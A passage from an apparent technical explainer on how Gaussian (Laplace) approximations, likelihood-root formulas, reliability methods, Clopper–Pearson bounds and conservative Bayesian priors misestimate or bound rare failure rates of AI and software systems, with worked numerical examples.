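| Cube root of the rate | 3.7 in 10,000 | 0.0113 | 9% too high | 0 |
| Log of the rate | 4 in 10,000 | 0.033 | 3 times too high | −0.5 |
| Average number of tests per failure | 5 in 10,000 | 0.13 | 13 times too high | −1.8 |

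### The third derivative and the direction of the error

The skew in the table comes from the third derivative of the log density, which sets the size of the cubic term that the Laplace approximation drops. If the third derivative is positive in the direction of higher failure rates, the true density falls more slowly than the Gaussian on that side, at least near the peak, and the Gaussian probably underestimates the probability of high failure rates. If the third derivative is negative, the Gaussian probably overestimates that probability.

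The raw third derivative depends on the units, so it is useful to divide it by h^1.5, where h is the size of the curvature at the peak:

a = f‴(m)/h^1.5

On the ordinary scale, the third derivative of 3 log μ − μ is 6/μ³, which is 0.222 at the peak, so a = +1.15. On the log scale, the third derivative is −exp(u), which is −4 at the peak, so a = −0.5. If the dangerous direction is downward, as it is for the number of tests per failure, a needs the opposite sign.

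Bortolato, Bertolino and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Discrepancy Measure*, derive a tail formula that makes the role of the sign explicit. For a threshold z standard deviations above the peak, they add a correction to the Gaussian probability:

(a/6) · (z² + 2) · φ(z)

Here φ is the standard Gaussian density. Everything except a is positive, so the sign of a determines whether the correction raises or lowers the estimate. The size of the correction is less reliable than its direction this far into the tail. On the ordinary scale, the correction raises the three-failure estimate from 0.000027 to 0.00043, which is still 24 times too low.

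Bortolato and colleagues also test the Gaussian on waiting times, in one example using six with an average of 1.2. The exact posterior probability that the true average is above 2.4 is 0.084, while the Gaussian gives 0.007. The exact probability that it is below 0.6 is 0.020, while the Gaussian gives 0.11. If these were times between failures of an AI system, short waits would be the concern, and the Gaussian would overstate the probability of a true average below 0.6 by a factor of about 5.

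For ordinary pass-or-fail tests with a flat prior, when the Gaussian is fitted to the failure rate itself, the third derivative at the peak is positive whenever fewer than half of the tests fail. This is consistent with Dudley and Haughton's case of 6 failures in 50 tests, where the Gaussian put far too little probability on high failure rates. On the log-odds scale, the third derivative is negative whenever the failure rate at the peak is below one half.

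The cube root does well in the table because, on that scale, the third derivative of the log-likelihood is exactly zero at the peak for any number of failures. Dudley and Haughton describe a scale, based on the likelihood ratio, on which the whole likelihood is exactly Gaussian. More accurate tail formulas use this scale.

Skewness is often the main problem in practice. In *Skewed Bernstein-von Mises theorem and skew-modal approximations*, Durante, Pozza and Szabo (2023) attribute the Gaussian's errors on two clinical datasets mainly to its lack of skewness. One dataset has 27 observations and 3 unknowns, and the other has 333 observations and more than 100 unknowns. They also prove that allowing for skewness doesn't change the estimated probability of an event that is symmetric around the Gaussian's centre, because the cubic term raises the probability on one side by as much as it lowers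 it on the other.

The error in a two-sided check can therefore look tolerable even when the error on one side is large. In the three-failure example, the Gaussian on the ordinary scale puts 13% of its probability more than 1.5 standard deviations from the peak, but the true figure is 19%. The Gaussian splits its 13% equally between the two sides, while nearly all of the true 19% is on the side of higher failure rates.

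### Why the sign at the peak is only a guide

If the third derivative has the same sign everywhere, that sign determines the direction of the error. When it is positive over the whole range, the true log density minus the parabola increases from left to right, and the true distribution has more probability than the Gaussian above every threshold. On the ordinary scale, the third derivative for the three-failure posterior is 6/μ³, which is positive for every positive μ, so the Gaussian underestimates the probability of exceeding any limit the developer might choose. On the log scale, the third derivative is −exp(u), which is always negative, so the Gaussian always overestimates that probability.

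An evaluator can check this only with a formula for the whole density. The third derivative at the peak, like the curvature, describes the density only near the peak, so it can't show a separate source of risk further out. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the tests missed a kind of use in which the system often fails, which would put the true failure rate between 5 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. This possibility adds a small bump to the posterior, far from the peak. Near the peak it only multiplies the density by 0.99, so the peak's location and the log density's curvature and third derivative there stay the same.

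For a limit of 3 in 1,000, the Gaussian on the log scale puts the probability of exceeding it at 28 in a million. Without the bump, the exact probability is about 5 in 10 billion, so the estimate is far too high, as the negative sign suggests. With the bump, the exact probability is about 1 in 100, so the same estimate is about 360 times too low. The sign is still negative, so it wrongly suggests that the estimate is too high.

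The sign of the third derivative does not help with symmetric distributions either, because their third derivative is zero at the peak. Student's t is symmetric, and its Laplace approximation was still far too low in the tail.

### No failures at all

If the system passes all 10,000 tests, the posterior slopes steeply down from its peak at zero, so the Laplace approximation does not apply on the ordinary scale. With the Poisson approximation, the log density is a straight line, −μ, so there is no curvature to fit. The usual standard error, √(q(1 − q)/n), is zero when the observed failure rate q is zero, which, taken literally, would rule out any failure rate above zero.

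The exact binomial form gives the log density some curvature, but the fitted Gaussian is still not useful. The log density is 10,000 log(1 − r), and its second derivative at zero is −10,000, which gives a standard deviation of 0.01. A Gaussian centred at zero with that width gives a 46% probability of a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, while the correct figure is 0.0045%.

The density does have a peak on the log scale. Its logarithm there is u − exp(u), which is highest at u = 0, where the second derivative is −1. The peak arises because the Jacobian reduces the density toward zero at very small rates. The Gaussian is therefore centred at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, although the system never failed.

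The resulting estimates are too high, as the negative third derivative suggests. The exact probability that the failure rate is above 3 in 10,000 is 0.050, but the Gaussian gives 0.136. For a rate above 1 in 1,000, the exact probability is 0.000045 and the Gaussian gives 0.011, which is more than 200 times as high. A developer relying on the Gaussian might reject a system that the tests support quite strongly.

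The prior also matters more when there are no failures. Bochkina and Green show that when the true value is at the edge of its range, the prior's behaviour near that edge affects the shape of the posterior even as the amount of data grows without limit. Switching from a flat prior to the Jeffreys prior lowers the exact probability of a rate above 3 in 10,000 from 0.050 to 0.014. A prior proportional to 1/r gives no valid posterior, because the total probability is infinite. With a flat prior, the exact answer takes one line to calculate, and exact upper bounds for zero failures are just as easy.

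### When "underestimates" is right

The claim that a Laplace approximation underestimates rare failures is correct for the most common calculation, which fits a Gaussian directly to the failure rate after a few failures in many tests. This Gaussian gives too little probability to high failure rates. The claim is wrong if the Gaussian is fitted to the same data on the log or log-odds scale, because it then gives high failure rates too much probability. With no failures, a Gaussian can't be validly fitted on the ordinary scale.

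The claim also depends on which probability the evaluator wants. The factor of 390 is an error in the probability that the failure rate exceeds a limit. The Gaussian is much more accurate for the probability that the next use of the system fails, which is the average of the failure rate over the posterior. The exact value is 4 in 10,000, while the ordinary-scale Gaussian gives 3 in 10,000 and the log-scale one gives 4.5 in 10,000.

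With more failures, Gaussians fitted on the two scales give closer estimates when compared at the same exact probability. Suppose the system fails 30 of 100,000 tests, the same observed rate as before. The exact probability that the failure rate exceeds about 4.5 in 10,000 is now 0.0103. A Gaussian fitted to the rate gives 0.0026, about 4 times too low, and one fitted to the log of the rate gives 0.017, about 1.7 times too high.

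## Local approximations that do better in the tail

The Gaussians in the three-failure example were wrong because they extrapolated from the curvature at the peak to the likelihood at the limit, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. An evaluator with the test results can calculate that likelihood directly. Some better approximations use the limit itself, and others keep more terms of the expansion at the peak. Using the limit works much better for rare failures.

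### The likelihood root

The log density of a Gaussian falls by z²/2 between its peak and a point z standard deviations away. A fall of D therefore corresponds to a distance of √(2D) standard deviations. The likelihood root method takes D to be the fall in the log likelihood of all the tests together, from its peak to the limit. The estimate is then the Gaussian probability of being more than √(2D) standard deviations above the mean.

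For 3 failures in 10,000 tests, the log likelihood is 3 log μ − μ, where μ is the expected number of failures. It falls from 0.30 at the peak, μ = 3, to −3.09 at the limit, μ = 10. The drop, D, is 3.39, so √(2D) is 2.60. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds 2.60 with probability 0.0046. The exact answer is 0.0103, so this estimate is too low by a factor of a little over 2, while the Laplace approximation on the same scale was too low by a factor of 390.

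The estimate is also the same on every scale. Taking the log of the failure rate changes the number used for the limit but not the likelihood there. The evaluator therefore no longer has to choose a scale, a choice that changed the Laplace estimate from 0.000027 to 0.13.

Dudley and Haughton prove a guarantee about this method's relative error. For any tolerance, there is a sample size beyond which, for every limit, either the ratio of the estimate to the true posterior probability is within the tolerance of one, or both probabilities are exponentially small in the number of observations. The relative error therefore goes to zero for limits near the peak and at intermediate distances, but it may settle at a nonzero value for a limit at a fixed distance from the peak.

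### Allowing for the prior

The likelihood root does not use the prior, which explains most of its remaining error. In the three-failure example, the exact probability of exceeding the limit is 0.0103 under the flat prior and 0.0056 under the Jeffreys prior. The likelihood root gives 0.0046 in both cases, which is 55% too low under the flat prior and 17% too low under the Jeffreys prior.

Dudley and Haughton correct for this with what they call a sharpened approximation. Their simplest version, for one unknown, is

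Q(z) · (z√h / s) · (prior density at the limit / prior density at the peak)

Here z is √(2D), Q(z) is the Gaussian probability beyond z, h is the size of the log likelihood's curvature at its peak, and s is the size of its slope at the limit. In the three-failure example, h is 1/3 and s is 0.7. The flat prior has the same density at the peak and the limit, so the correction factor is 2.60 × 0.577 / 0.7 = 2.15. The estimate rises to 0.0099, which is 4% too low.

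On the scale where the likelihood is exactly Gaussian, one unit covers about 1.7 expected failures near the peak and 3.7 near the limit. A prior that is flat in the failure rate therefore gives a unit near the limit more weight than one near the peak, by the factor of 2.15.

More elaborate formulas are even more accurate. DiCiccio and Martin's formula adds a term to Q(z) instead of multiplying it, and gives 0.0106, which is 2% too high. Dudley and Haughton's second-order version, which also uses derivatives of the prior on the Gaussian scale, is within 0.04% of the exact answer.

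They tested these formulas on the binomial examples where the classical Gaussian did badly. The table gives the relative error in the posterior probability that the failure rate is at least 30%.

| Data | Prior | Exact probability | Likelihood root | First sharpened formula | DiCiccio–Martin formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 failures in 50 | Jeffreys | 0.00137 | −9.1% | −1.0% | −0.3% |
| 6 failures in 50 | Flat | 0.00196 | −36% | −2.3% | +0.9% |
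| 1,329 failures in 5,000 | Jeffreys | 5 in 100 million | −1.2% | −0.04% | under 0.001% |
| 1,329 failures in 5,000 | Flat | 5 in 100 million | −4.9% | −0.15% | under 0.001% |
| 1,300 failures in 5,000 | Jeffreys | 2 in 10 billion | −1.4% | −0.03% | under 0.001% |

The last row comes from the series in which the observed rate stayed fixed and the classical Gaussian got worse with more data. In that series, the likelihood root's error levels off at about 1.4%, while the first sharpened formula's error keeps shrinking.

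An evaluator with a single failure rate and a standard prior does not need these formulas, because software can calculate the exact posterior in one line of code. The formulas are more useful when there are other unknowns, such as the grader's error rate. D is then the difference between the best fit overall and the best fit with the failure rate held at the limit. The sharpened formula also needs the curvature in the other unknowns at both fits. Dudley and Haughton warn that relative errors could be larger in such cases, of order 1/n. Their theorem also requires a single best-fitting parameter value and a nondegenerate Fisher information matrix, so it does not apply to the weights of a typical neural network.

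The likelihood root is a poor choice when there are no failures. For a limit of 1 in 1,000 after 10,000 passes, D is 10 and the estimate is 0.0000039, about 12 times too low. The sharpened formula does not apply here because, in the Poisson approximation, the log likelihood has no curvature at its peak.

These formulas also cannot account for a separate source of risk beyond the limit. In the earlier example with a 1% chance that the tests missed a dangerous kind of use, the first sharpened formula puts the probability of exceeding 3 in 1,000 at 4.7 in 10 billion. That is within 1% of the correct answer if the posterior leaves out the extra risk, but about 20 million times too low if the posterior includes it.

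### Correcting the Gaussian for skewness

Another approach keeps the expansion at the peak but restores the cubic term of the log density's Taylor expansion, which the Laplace approximation drops. Katsevich (2023), in *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions*, multiplies the Gaussian density by 1 + S, where S is that cubic term. With one unknown, S is az³/6, where z is the distance from the peak in standard deviations and a is the scaled third derivative from the worked example. This gives the same tail probability as Bortolato and colleagues' formula.

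This works very well for some quantities. In the three-failure example, it moves the mean from 3 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, which is the exact value. An evaluator could rely on it here to estimate the probability that the next use fails.

In the tail, however, the corrected probability of exceeding the limit is too low on both scales. On the ordinary scale, it is still 24 times too low, as the worked example showed. On the log scale, the correction lowers the estimate from about 3 times too high to 0.0002, which is about 50 times too low.

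The correction fails because 1 + S approximates exp(S) well only when S is small. At the limit on the ordinary scale, S is 12.7, so the correction multiplies the Gaussian density by 13.7. The true density there is 119 times the Gaussian density if both are scaled to the same peak height. On the log scale, 1 + S is negative for failure rates above about 12.6 in 10,000, and these negative densities cancel most of the tail. On the ordinary scale, 1 + S is negative for failure rates below zero, so the approximation gives these impossible rates a total probability of −4.4%.

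Katsevich proves that the correction generally reduces the absolute error in an estimated average or probability from order 1/√n to order 1/n when the number of unknowns, d, is fixed. If d can grow, the bounds on this error are of order d/√n before the correction and d²/n after it, apart from factors that depend on the model.

For a rare event with Gaussian probability p, the main part of the bound is proportional to the standard deviation of the event's indicator (one if the event happens, zero otherwise), which is about √p. The bound therefore shrinks more slowly than the probability as events get rarer. For a one-in-a-million event, √p is 0.001, which is 1,000 times the probability. A separate guarantee for quantiles covers only a fixed central range, and the numerical test used the 95% quantile.

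The cubic term can also indicate how inaccurate the uncorrected Gaussian is. Half the average absolute value of S under the Gaussian estimates the total variation distance between the Gaussian and the posterior. Computing this estimate requires only derivatives at the peak, whereas the bounds of Kasprzak and colleagues require a search around the peak. For three failures, the estimate is 0.15, about 15 times the probability the evaluator wants to know. Katsevich cautions that the estimate is only heuristic without a bound on the remaining error.

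Durante and colleagues avoid negative densities by multiplying the Gaussian density by 2F instead of 1 + S, where F is a function of the cubic term and always lies between 0 and 1. This gives a proper distribution that is easy to sample from. Its total variation distance from the posterior shrinks at a rate of about 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the Gaussian. They call this convergence result a skewed Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

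In their simulation with 100 observations from an exponential distribution, the total variation distance fell from about 0.06 to 0.012, which the ordinary Gaussian needed about 2,470 observations to match. They centred both approximations using the true parameter, but they prove the same convergence rate for a practical version centred at the posterior's peak.

However, 2F cannot exceed 2, so the practical version can at most double the Laplace approximation's tail probability. In the three-failure example on the ordinary scale, the result is at most 0.000053, which is still about 195 times too low. This is consistent with the total variation theorem, which bounds absolute error, because the absolute error here is only about 0.01.

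*Skew-symmetric approximations of posterior distributions* (Pozza, Durante and Szabo, 2024) extends the idea to any symmetric approximation. The method compares the posterior density at each point with the density at its mirror image across the centre, and shifts probability toward the point with the higher density. The paper proves that this reduces the total variation distance from the posterior at any sample size. Katsevich points out that such a guarantee does not extend to every individual quantity an analyst might estimate. The method also can still at most double the Gaussian density. The mirror image of 10 expected failures around a peak of 3 is −4, which is impossible, so the method doubles the density at 10 and everywhere above it, and again gives a probability of 0.000053.

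### Expanding at the most probable failure

An evaluator can also move the expansion to the edge of the failure region. In the three-failure example, the log posterior density has a slope of −0.7 at the limit. If it continued as a straight line, the probability beyond the limit would be the density there divided by 0.7, or 0.00757 / 0.7 = 0.0108, which is about 5% too high. With no failures, the log density is a straight line in the Poisson approximation, so the method gives the exact answer, 0.000045.

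This estimate overstates the probability of failure, which is the safer error, whenever the log density curves downward beyond the limit, because the tangent line then lies above the curve. But it requires the actual height of the posterior density, including the normalizing constant that the Laplace approximation can ignore.

Engineers use a version of this idea to estimate how often structures fail. Suppose an evaluator tests a driving system in a simulator with several random inputs, such as the friction of the road and the speeds of other cars. The evaluator transforms the inputs into independent standard Gaussians. The combinations of inputs that lead to a crash form the failure region. The density of the inputs depends only on the distance from the origin and decreases with it, so the most probable failure is the point in the failure region nearest to the origin, at a distance √λ.

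A first-order reliability method replaces the boundary of the failure region with a flat surface through that point. The estimated probability of failure is then the Gaussian probability beyond √λ standard deviations, which is one in a million for a distance of 4.75. A second-order method also uses the curvature of the boundary. Katsevich and Katsevich (2025), in *Asymptotic analysis of rare events in high dimensions*, give the formula

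P(failure) ≈ exp(−λ/2) / √(2πλ · det H)

Here λ measures how extreme the failure is, and H describes how quickly the boundary moves away from the sphere of equally probable points. H is the identity matrix plus the matrix of the boundary's second derivatives, in units where the nearest failure is at distance 1. Det H is 1 for a flat boundary.

Curvature can change the estimate substantially. Let d be the number of directions along the boundary, which is one fewer than the number of random inputs. If the boundary bends away from the origin with a second derivative of 1 in every direction, det H is 2ᵈ. The second-order estimate is then lower than the flat one by a factor of 5.7 for d = 5 and about 1,000 for d = 20. If the boundary bends toward the origin, the flat estimate is too low instead.

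Unlike a Laplace approximation to the whole distribution, this method uses the quadratic expansion only to describe how the density falls along the boundary near the most probable failure. The density falls exponentially with depth into the failure region, as in the example with one unknown. Katsevich and Katsevich also derive a formula for non-Gaussian densities. The formula avoids the change of variables that second-order reliability methods need, which can be hard to compute when there are many inputs.

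### Too many dimensions

For a typical curved boundary, the second-order formula is reliable only if d² is small compared with λ. Katsevich and Katsevich prove that its relative error is generally at most of order d²/λ, and they construct a case where the error is that large. An evaluator needs a guarantee about relative error, and this result gives one, but the condition on d² is hard to meet.

One of their examples has a boundary that is flat at the most probable failure and then bends away with the fourth power of the distance. The second derivatives there are zero, so the second-order formula gives the same answer for every d. The next term in the expansion multiplies that answer by

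1 − (d² + 2d + 24) / (24λ)

For a one-in-a-million event, λ is about 22.6. The correction is about 11% for d = 5 and 86% for d = 20. At d = 22 it exceeds 100%, which makes the corrected probability negative. The expansion is no longer valid at that point, so adding this term cannot fix the estimate.

Rarer events satisfy the condition only slightly more easily, because λ grows with the logarithm of the rarity. With a flat boundary, λ is 36 for a one-in-a-billion event and about 50 for a one-in-a-trillion event. Satisfying the condition with a million directions would require a λ far greater than 10¹². Even a λ of 10¹² corresponds to a probability with more than 200 billion zeros after the decimal point, which is far smaller than any failure rate that matters to an evaluator.

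The condition can be weaker if the boundary is nearly flat. For instance, when its second derivatives are 1/d in every direction, the proof requires only that d/λ be small, and the error is then of order 1/λ if d is not too small. An evaluator would need evidence that a model's failure boundary has such a shape. Small curvature at one point is not enough, as the example with the fourth power shows.

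Here d is the number of uncertain quantities, which need not be the number of parameters in the model. If only the failure rate is unknown, d is 1 even for a system with a trillion weights, but if the weights themselves are unknown, d is the number of weights. For a posterior, λ is the number of observations, n, so d² must again be small compared with n. This is as unrealistic for a network with millions of weights as it was for the ordinary Laplace approximation.

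### Failure regions that are disconnected or unknown

The formula also assumes that a single point dominates. Katsevich and Katsevich require the log density to fall steadily with distance from the most probable failure, so that everything outside its neighbourhood contributes almost nothing. An AI system may fail in many unrelated situations. If 100 separate regions each have a probability of one in a million, the total is 1 in 10,000, and an expansion around one of them gives an estimate 100 times too low. An evaluator who knows all the regions can expand around each one and add the results, but the total will be too high if the regions overlap.

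The formula covers only the failure regions that the evaluator knows about. Suppose a search finds a failure 4.75 standard deviations away but misses another region whose boundary is flat and only 4 standard deviations away. The known region has a probability of one in a million and the missed one about 32 in a million, so the estimate is about 33 times too low. The estimate's theoretical error is small, but it applies only to the region the search found and doesn't account for the missed one.

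Reliability methods are also harder to apply to language models. Prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, so the set of prompts that lead to a failure has no smooth boundary with a slope and curvature. An evaluator could apply the formula to a continuous representation of the prompts, but would then need to know how probable each point is in real use. The methods are better suited to a simulator that has a few continuous inputs and has been thoroughly searched for failures.

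## Upper bounds from few or no failures

An evaluator can calculate an upper bound on a failure rate without fitting a Gaussian. If the tests are independent draws from the distribution of real uses, the number of failures has a binomial distribution, which gives the bound for any number of failures, including zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system passes all n of its tests. If its true failure rate is r, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

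(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · log(1 − r) = −2.996. For small r, log(1 − r) is very close to −r, so

r ≈ 3/n

If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 3 in 10,000, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million such tests. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Sampling methods that deliberately make failures common can reduce the number of tests needed.

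The 95% describes the procedure. A system whose true failure rate is above the bound given by a clean run has less than a 5% chance of producing that run. The rule is also hard for good systems to pass. A system with a true failure rate of exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million tests without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system needs a true rate of about 1/28 of the limit.

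### Clopper–Pearson bounds

The same reasoning works after some failures. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, published in 1934, is the rate at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would have a probability of 5%. For 3 failures in 10,000 tests, with μ again standing for the expected number of failures, the equation is

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.05

The solution is μ = 7.75, which gives a failure rate of 0.00078. The usual Gaussian bound is the observed rate plus 1.645 standard errors, or 0.0003 + 1.645 × 0.000173 = 0.00058.

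The left side of this equation is the formula that gave the exact posterior probability of 0.0103 at μ = 10 in the worked example. With a flat prior and a low failure rate, the Clopper–Pearson and Bayesian bounds are nearly equal. The developer with a limit of 1 in 1,000 can therefore release the system at 95% confidence but not at 99%, because 0.0103 is below 0.05 but slightly above 0.01. The Gaussian bound at 99% is 0.0007, so the system would pass by a wide margin.

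The table gives one-sided 95% upper bounds on the expected number of failures. Dividing each bound by the number of tests gives an upper bound on the failure rate.

| Failures observed | Exact bound | Gaussian bound | Gaussian error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 | no usable bound |
| 1 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 44% too low |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 31% too low |
| 3 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 25% too low |
| 5 | 10.5 | 8.7 | 17% too low |
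| 10 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 10% too low |

The exact column also gives the number of tests, in millions, needed for a bound of one in a million. An evaluator who expects one or two failures should plan for 5 or 6 million tests instead of 3 million.

These errors are small compared with the factor of 390 in the worked example, but they still make the Gaussian bound too low too often. A 95% upper bound should be below the true rate at most 5% of the time. If the true rate is 3 in 10,000, an evaluator running 10,000 tests will see either no failures or one failure 20% of the time, and in both cases the Gaussian bound is below the true rate.

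Software often reports two-sided intervals, which at 95% confidence leave 2.5% on each side. After n trials with no failures, the upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 3.7/n, so an evaluator should say whether a reported bound is one-sided or two-sided.

### Error bars in language-model evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues measured how often Gaussian error bars contain the true success rate in simulated evaluations. They drew success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated results for each on benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, producing 80,000 data sets in total. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, were also too narrow.

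The report on Meta's Llama 3 models also uses the standard error of a proportion, the practice they criticise. Evaluators often split benchmarks into small parts, so a large benchmark doesn't necessarily justify the formula. FrontierMath, a set of about 300 hard mathematics problems, has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

When a test has no failures, the bootstrap gives the same zero-width interval as the Gaussian formula, because resampling passes only produces more passes. In real results from a 20-question tool-use test, Bowyer and colleagues found some Gaussian intervals with zero width and others that extended below 0 or above 1.

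The 92.5% figure greatly overstates coverage for rare failures because it is an average over true failure rates from 0 to 1. If the true rate is one in a million and an evaluator runs 1,000 tests, there is a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures. In that case, the Gaussian interval contains only zero and misses the true rate, so its coverage is about 0.1%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an improved Gaussian method, and consider Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than necessary. That preference is sensible for comparing models on a benchmark, but for a safety limit the extra width is useful because it guarantees that the bound holds at least 95% of the time, whatever the true failure rate. The Wilson interval doesn't guarantee this. After n trials with no failures, its one-sided upper bound is 2.7/n, and a system with a failure rate just above that has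 a 6.7% chance of producing no failures, which exceeds the 5% allowed.

### From a failure rate to a deployment

A developer may care less about the rate than about whether anything will go wrong after release. With a flat prior, the probability that the next m uses are all clean, after n clean tests, is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

This is the average of (1 − r)ᵐ over the posterior. For 10,000 clean tests and a million uses, it is 10,001/1,010,001, or about 1%. The expected number of failures is about 100.

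Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive the equivalent formula for software that runs continuously. Assuming no useful prior knowledge, software that has run for a time t₀ without failure has a probability t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving a further time t. It therefore has an even chance of running for at least another t₀ before it fails. Testing without failure supports predictions about a period of similar length, but confidence drops quickly for longer periods.

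### Plugging in a single estimate

The common shortcut of calculating everything from one best estimate of the failure rate can underestimate the probability of many failures. Suppose a system fails 3 times in 10,000 tests. If the observed rate were exactly right, we would expect 3 failures in the next 10,000 uses, and the probability of more than 10 would be 0.00029. Averaging over the posterior with a flat prior gives 0.029, about 100 times as much. Part of the difference arises because the posterior mean is 4 failures instead of 3, but an expected count fixed at 4 still gives only 0.0028, so the rest comes from uncertainty about the rate.

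Averaging gives a higher answer because the probability of more than 10 failures rises faster and faster as the expected number μ increases toward 10. Rates above the best estimate therefore add more to the average than rates below it take away. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex (upward-bending) function is at least the function's value at the average input.

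The probability of more than k failures is convex in μ only while μ is below k, so the plug-in estimate is likely to be too low when nearly all plausible values of μ are below k. The probability of at least one failure (k = 0) is concave everywhere, so the plug-in estimate is too high. For example, after 10,000 clean tests, the posterior mean failure rate is about 1 in 10,000. Plugging it in gives a probability of about 4 in 10⁴⁴ that the next million uses are clean, whereas averaging over the posterior gives 1%. Plugging in the observed rate of zero instead underestimates the risk, because it predicts no failures at all.

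*Comparison Between Bayesian and Frequentist Tail Probability Estimates* (Shen, González-Arévalo and Pericchi, 2023) studies the same effect for the size of extreme events. For ten observations from an exponential distribution, averaging over the posterior under the paper's prior gives a probability of 0.00098 for a value more than 10 times the sample mean. The plug-in probability is 0.000045, about 22 times lower. At 20 times the mean, it is about 8,000 times lower.

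They argue that averaging over the unknown parameters gives a higher tail probability than plugging in a single estimate whenever the tail probability is convex in those parameters. Jensen's inequality proves this when the estimate is the posterior mean, but they use the maximum likelihood estimate. Their proof relies on the difference between the results from these two estimates vanishing far into the tail. The increase from averaging vanishes there too, so the general claim needs checking for each distribution. Their exponential example does not depend on that proof.

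Their motivating case is the rainfall in Venezuela in December 1999, which killed an estimated 30,000 people. One day's rain exceeded 410 mm. Analysts later fitted two models to the earlier data:

| Model | Plug-in estimate of how often such rain occurs | Averaged over the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, with a fixed tail shape | once in 17.6 million years | once in 2.17 million years |
| Generalised extreme value, with a flexible tail shape | once in 4,280 years | once in 660 years |

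Averaging raised the estimated probability by a factor of 6 to 8, while allowing a flexible tail raised it by a factor of more than 3,000. Averaging accounts for uncertainty about a model's parameters but can't correct a model with the wrong shape.

### Choosing a prior

When testing finds no failures, the prior affects predictions more than any other choice the evaluator makes. Under a flat prior, a failure rate between 50% and 51% is as likely as one between 0% and 1%, which few people would believe about a system close to release. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near zero. An evaluator who thinks the system may be incapable of the failure can also assign some probability to a rate of exactly zero.

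After the same 10,000 clean tests, these priors give very different probabilities that the next million uses will be clean:

| Prior | Probability of a million clean uses |
|---|---|
| Flat | 1% |
| Jeffreys | 10% |
| 1% at exactly zero, the rest flat | 99% |
| 1% at exactly zero, the rest placed as unfavourably as possible | 1.1% |

The apparently strong evidence of safety in the third row comes mostly from the flat part of the prior, which puts nearly all its weight on failure rates well above 1 in 10,000. The clean run rules those rates out, leaving little but the lump at zero. If the other 99% of the prior is instead at a rate of about 9 in a million, the tests can barely distinguish that rate from zero, so they raise the probability of a perfect system from 1% to only 1.1%. A system with that rate is almost certain to fail during a million uses.

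For some software, it is reasonable to put some prior probability on a failure rate of exactly zero. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that good development practice is better evidence that a program has no faults than that it has any particular nonzero failure rate. They also note that some nuclear protection systems could in principle consist of a few lines of code. A failure rate of exactly zero is much harder to defend for a language model that samples its words at random, because it usually gives even very unlikely outputs some probability.

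### Conservative Bayesian inference

The last row of the table uses conservative Bayesian inference. The evaluator states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "there is a 1% chance that the rate is zero". Many priors are consistent with these beliefs, so the evaluator finds the one that least supports the claim in question and reports the result for that prior.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) is an early formal treatment of the doubt that experts nearly always have about a safety claim. Even a small doubt can dominate the estimated probability of failure. Suppose an evaluator is 99% sure that a failure rate is at most one in a million, but doesn't know what the rate would be otherwise. In the worst case, the system always fails if the claim is false, so the probability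 that the next use fails is about 1%, or 10,000 times the claimed limit.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) find the worst prior for an evaluator who divides the possible failure rates into ranges and gives each range a probability. This prior places all the probability for each range at a single point, and they derive equations for finding those points. It shows how bad the result could be without contradicting the evaluator's stated beliefs. The evaluator doesn't have to believe that only those few failure rates are possible.

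With a flat prior, claiming 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will succeed requires 4,602 failure-free tests. The conservative calculation keeps only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to failure rates up to one in a million, between one in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. It requires 46,861 failure-free tests for the same claim. Across three claims and three choices of the upper dividing line, the conservative requirement ranges from about 39,000 to 52,000 tests, while the flat prior requires 4,602 in every case. The flat prior's lower requirement therefore depends on details that the evaluator did not justify, and without them the evaluator needs tens of thousands more tests.

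The stated beliefs matter more once a failure occurs. After one failure, the total number of tests needed for the 46-use claim rises to 9,229 with the flat prior and 52,320 with the conservative one. If the evaluator uses only two ranges, one failure can make the claim impossible to support, no matter how many tests succeed. The worst prior then puts the lower range's prior weight on a failure probability of exactly zero, which the failure has ruled out, and the remaining weight on a failure probability close to one. To avoid this, the evaluator needs evidence that the system is very reliable but not perfect.

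After a failure, developers usually fix the fault and start testing again. Salako and Muhammad cite work from 1997 showing that keeping the earlier results, counting the failure, and assuming that the fix changed nothing is more cautious than discarding those results. This assumption does not cover a fix that introduces a new fault.

The method still depends on judgement, because someone has to justify the stated probabilities. The worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another, so an evaluator who needs both a bound on the failure rate and a prediction about a million uses has to find the worst prior for each separately.

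### Limits of black-box testing

Two papers from 1993 argued that black-box testing, which means running a system and checking its outputs without examining how it works, cannot establish the reliability that some software needs. Their standard example was a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer with no prior knowledge would need to see a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years, before giving the system an even chance of running another billion hours without failure.

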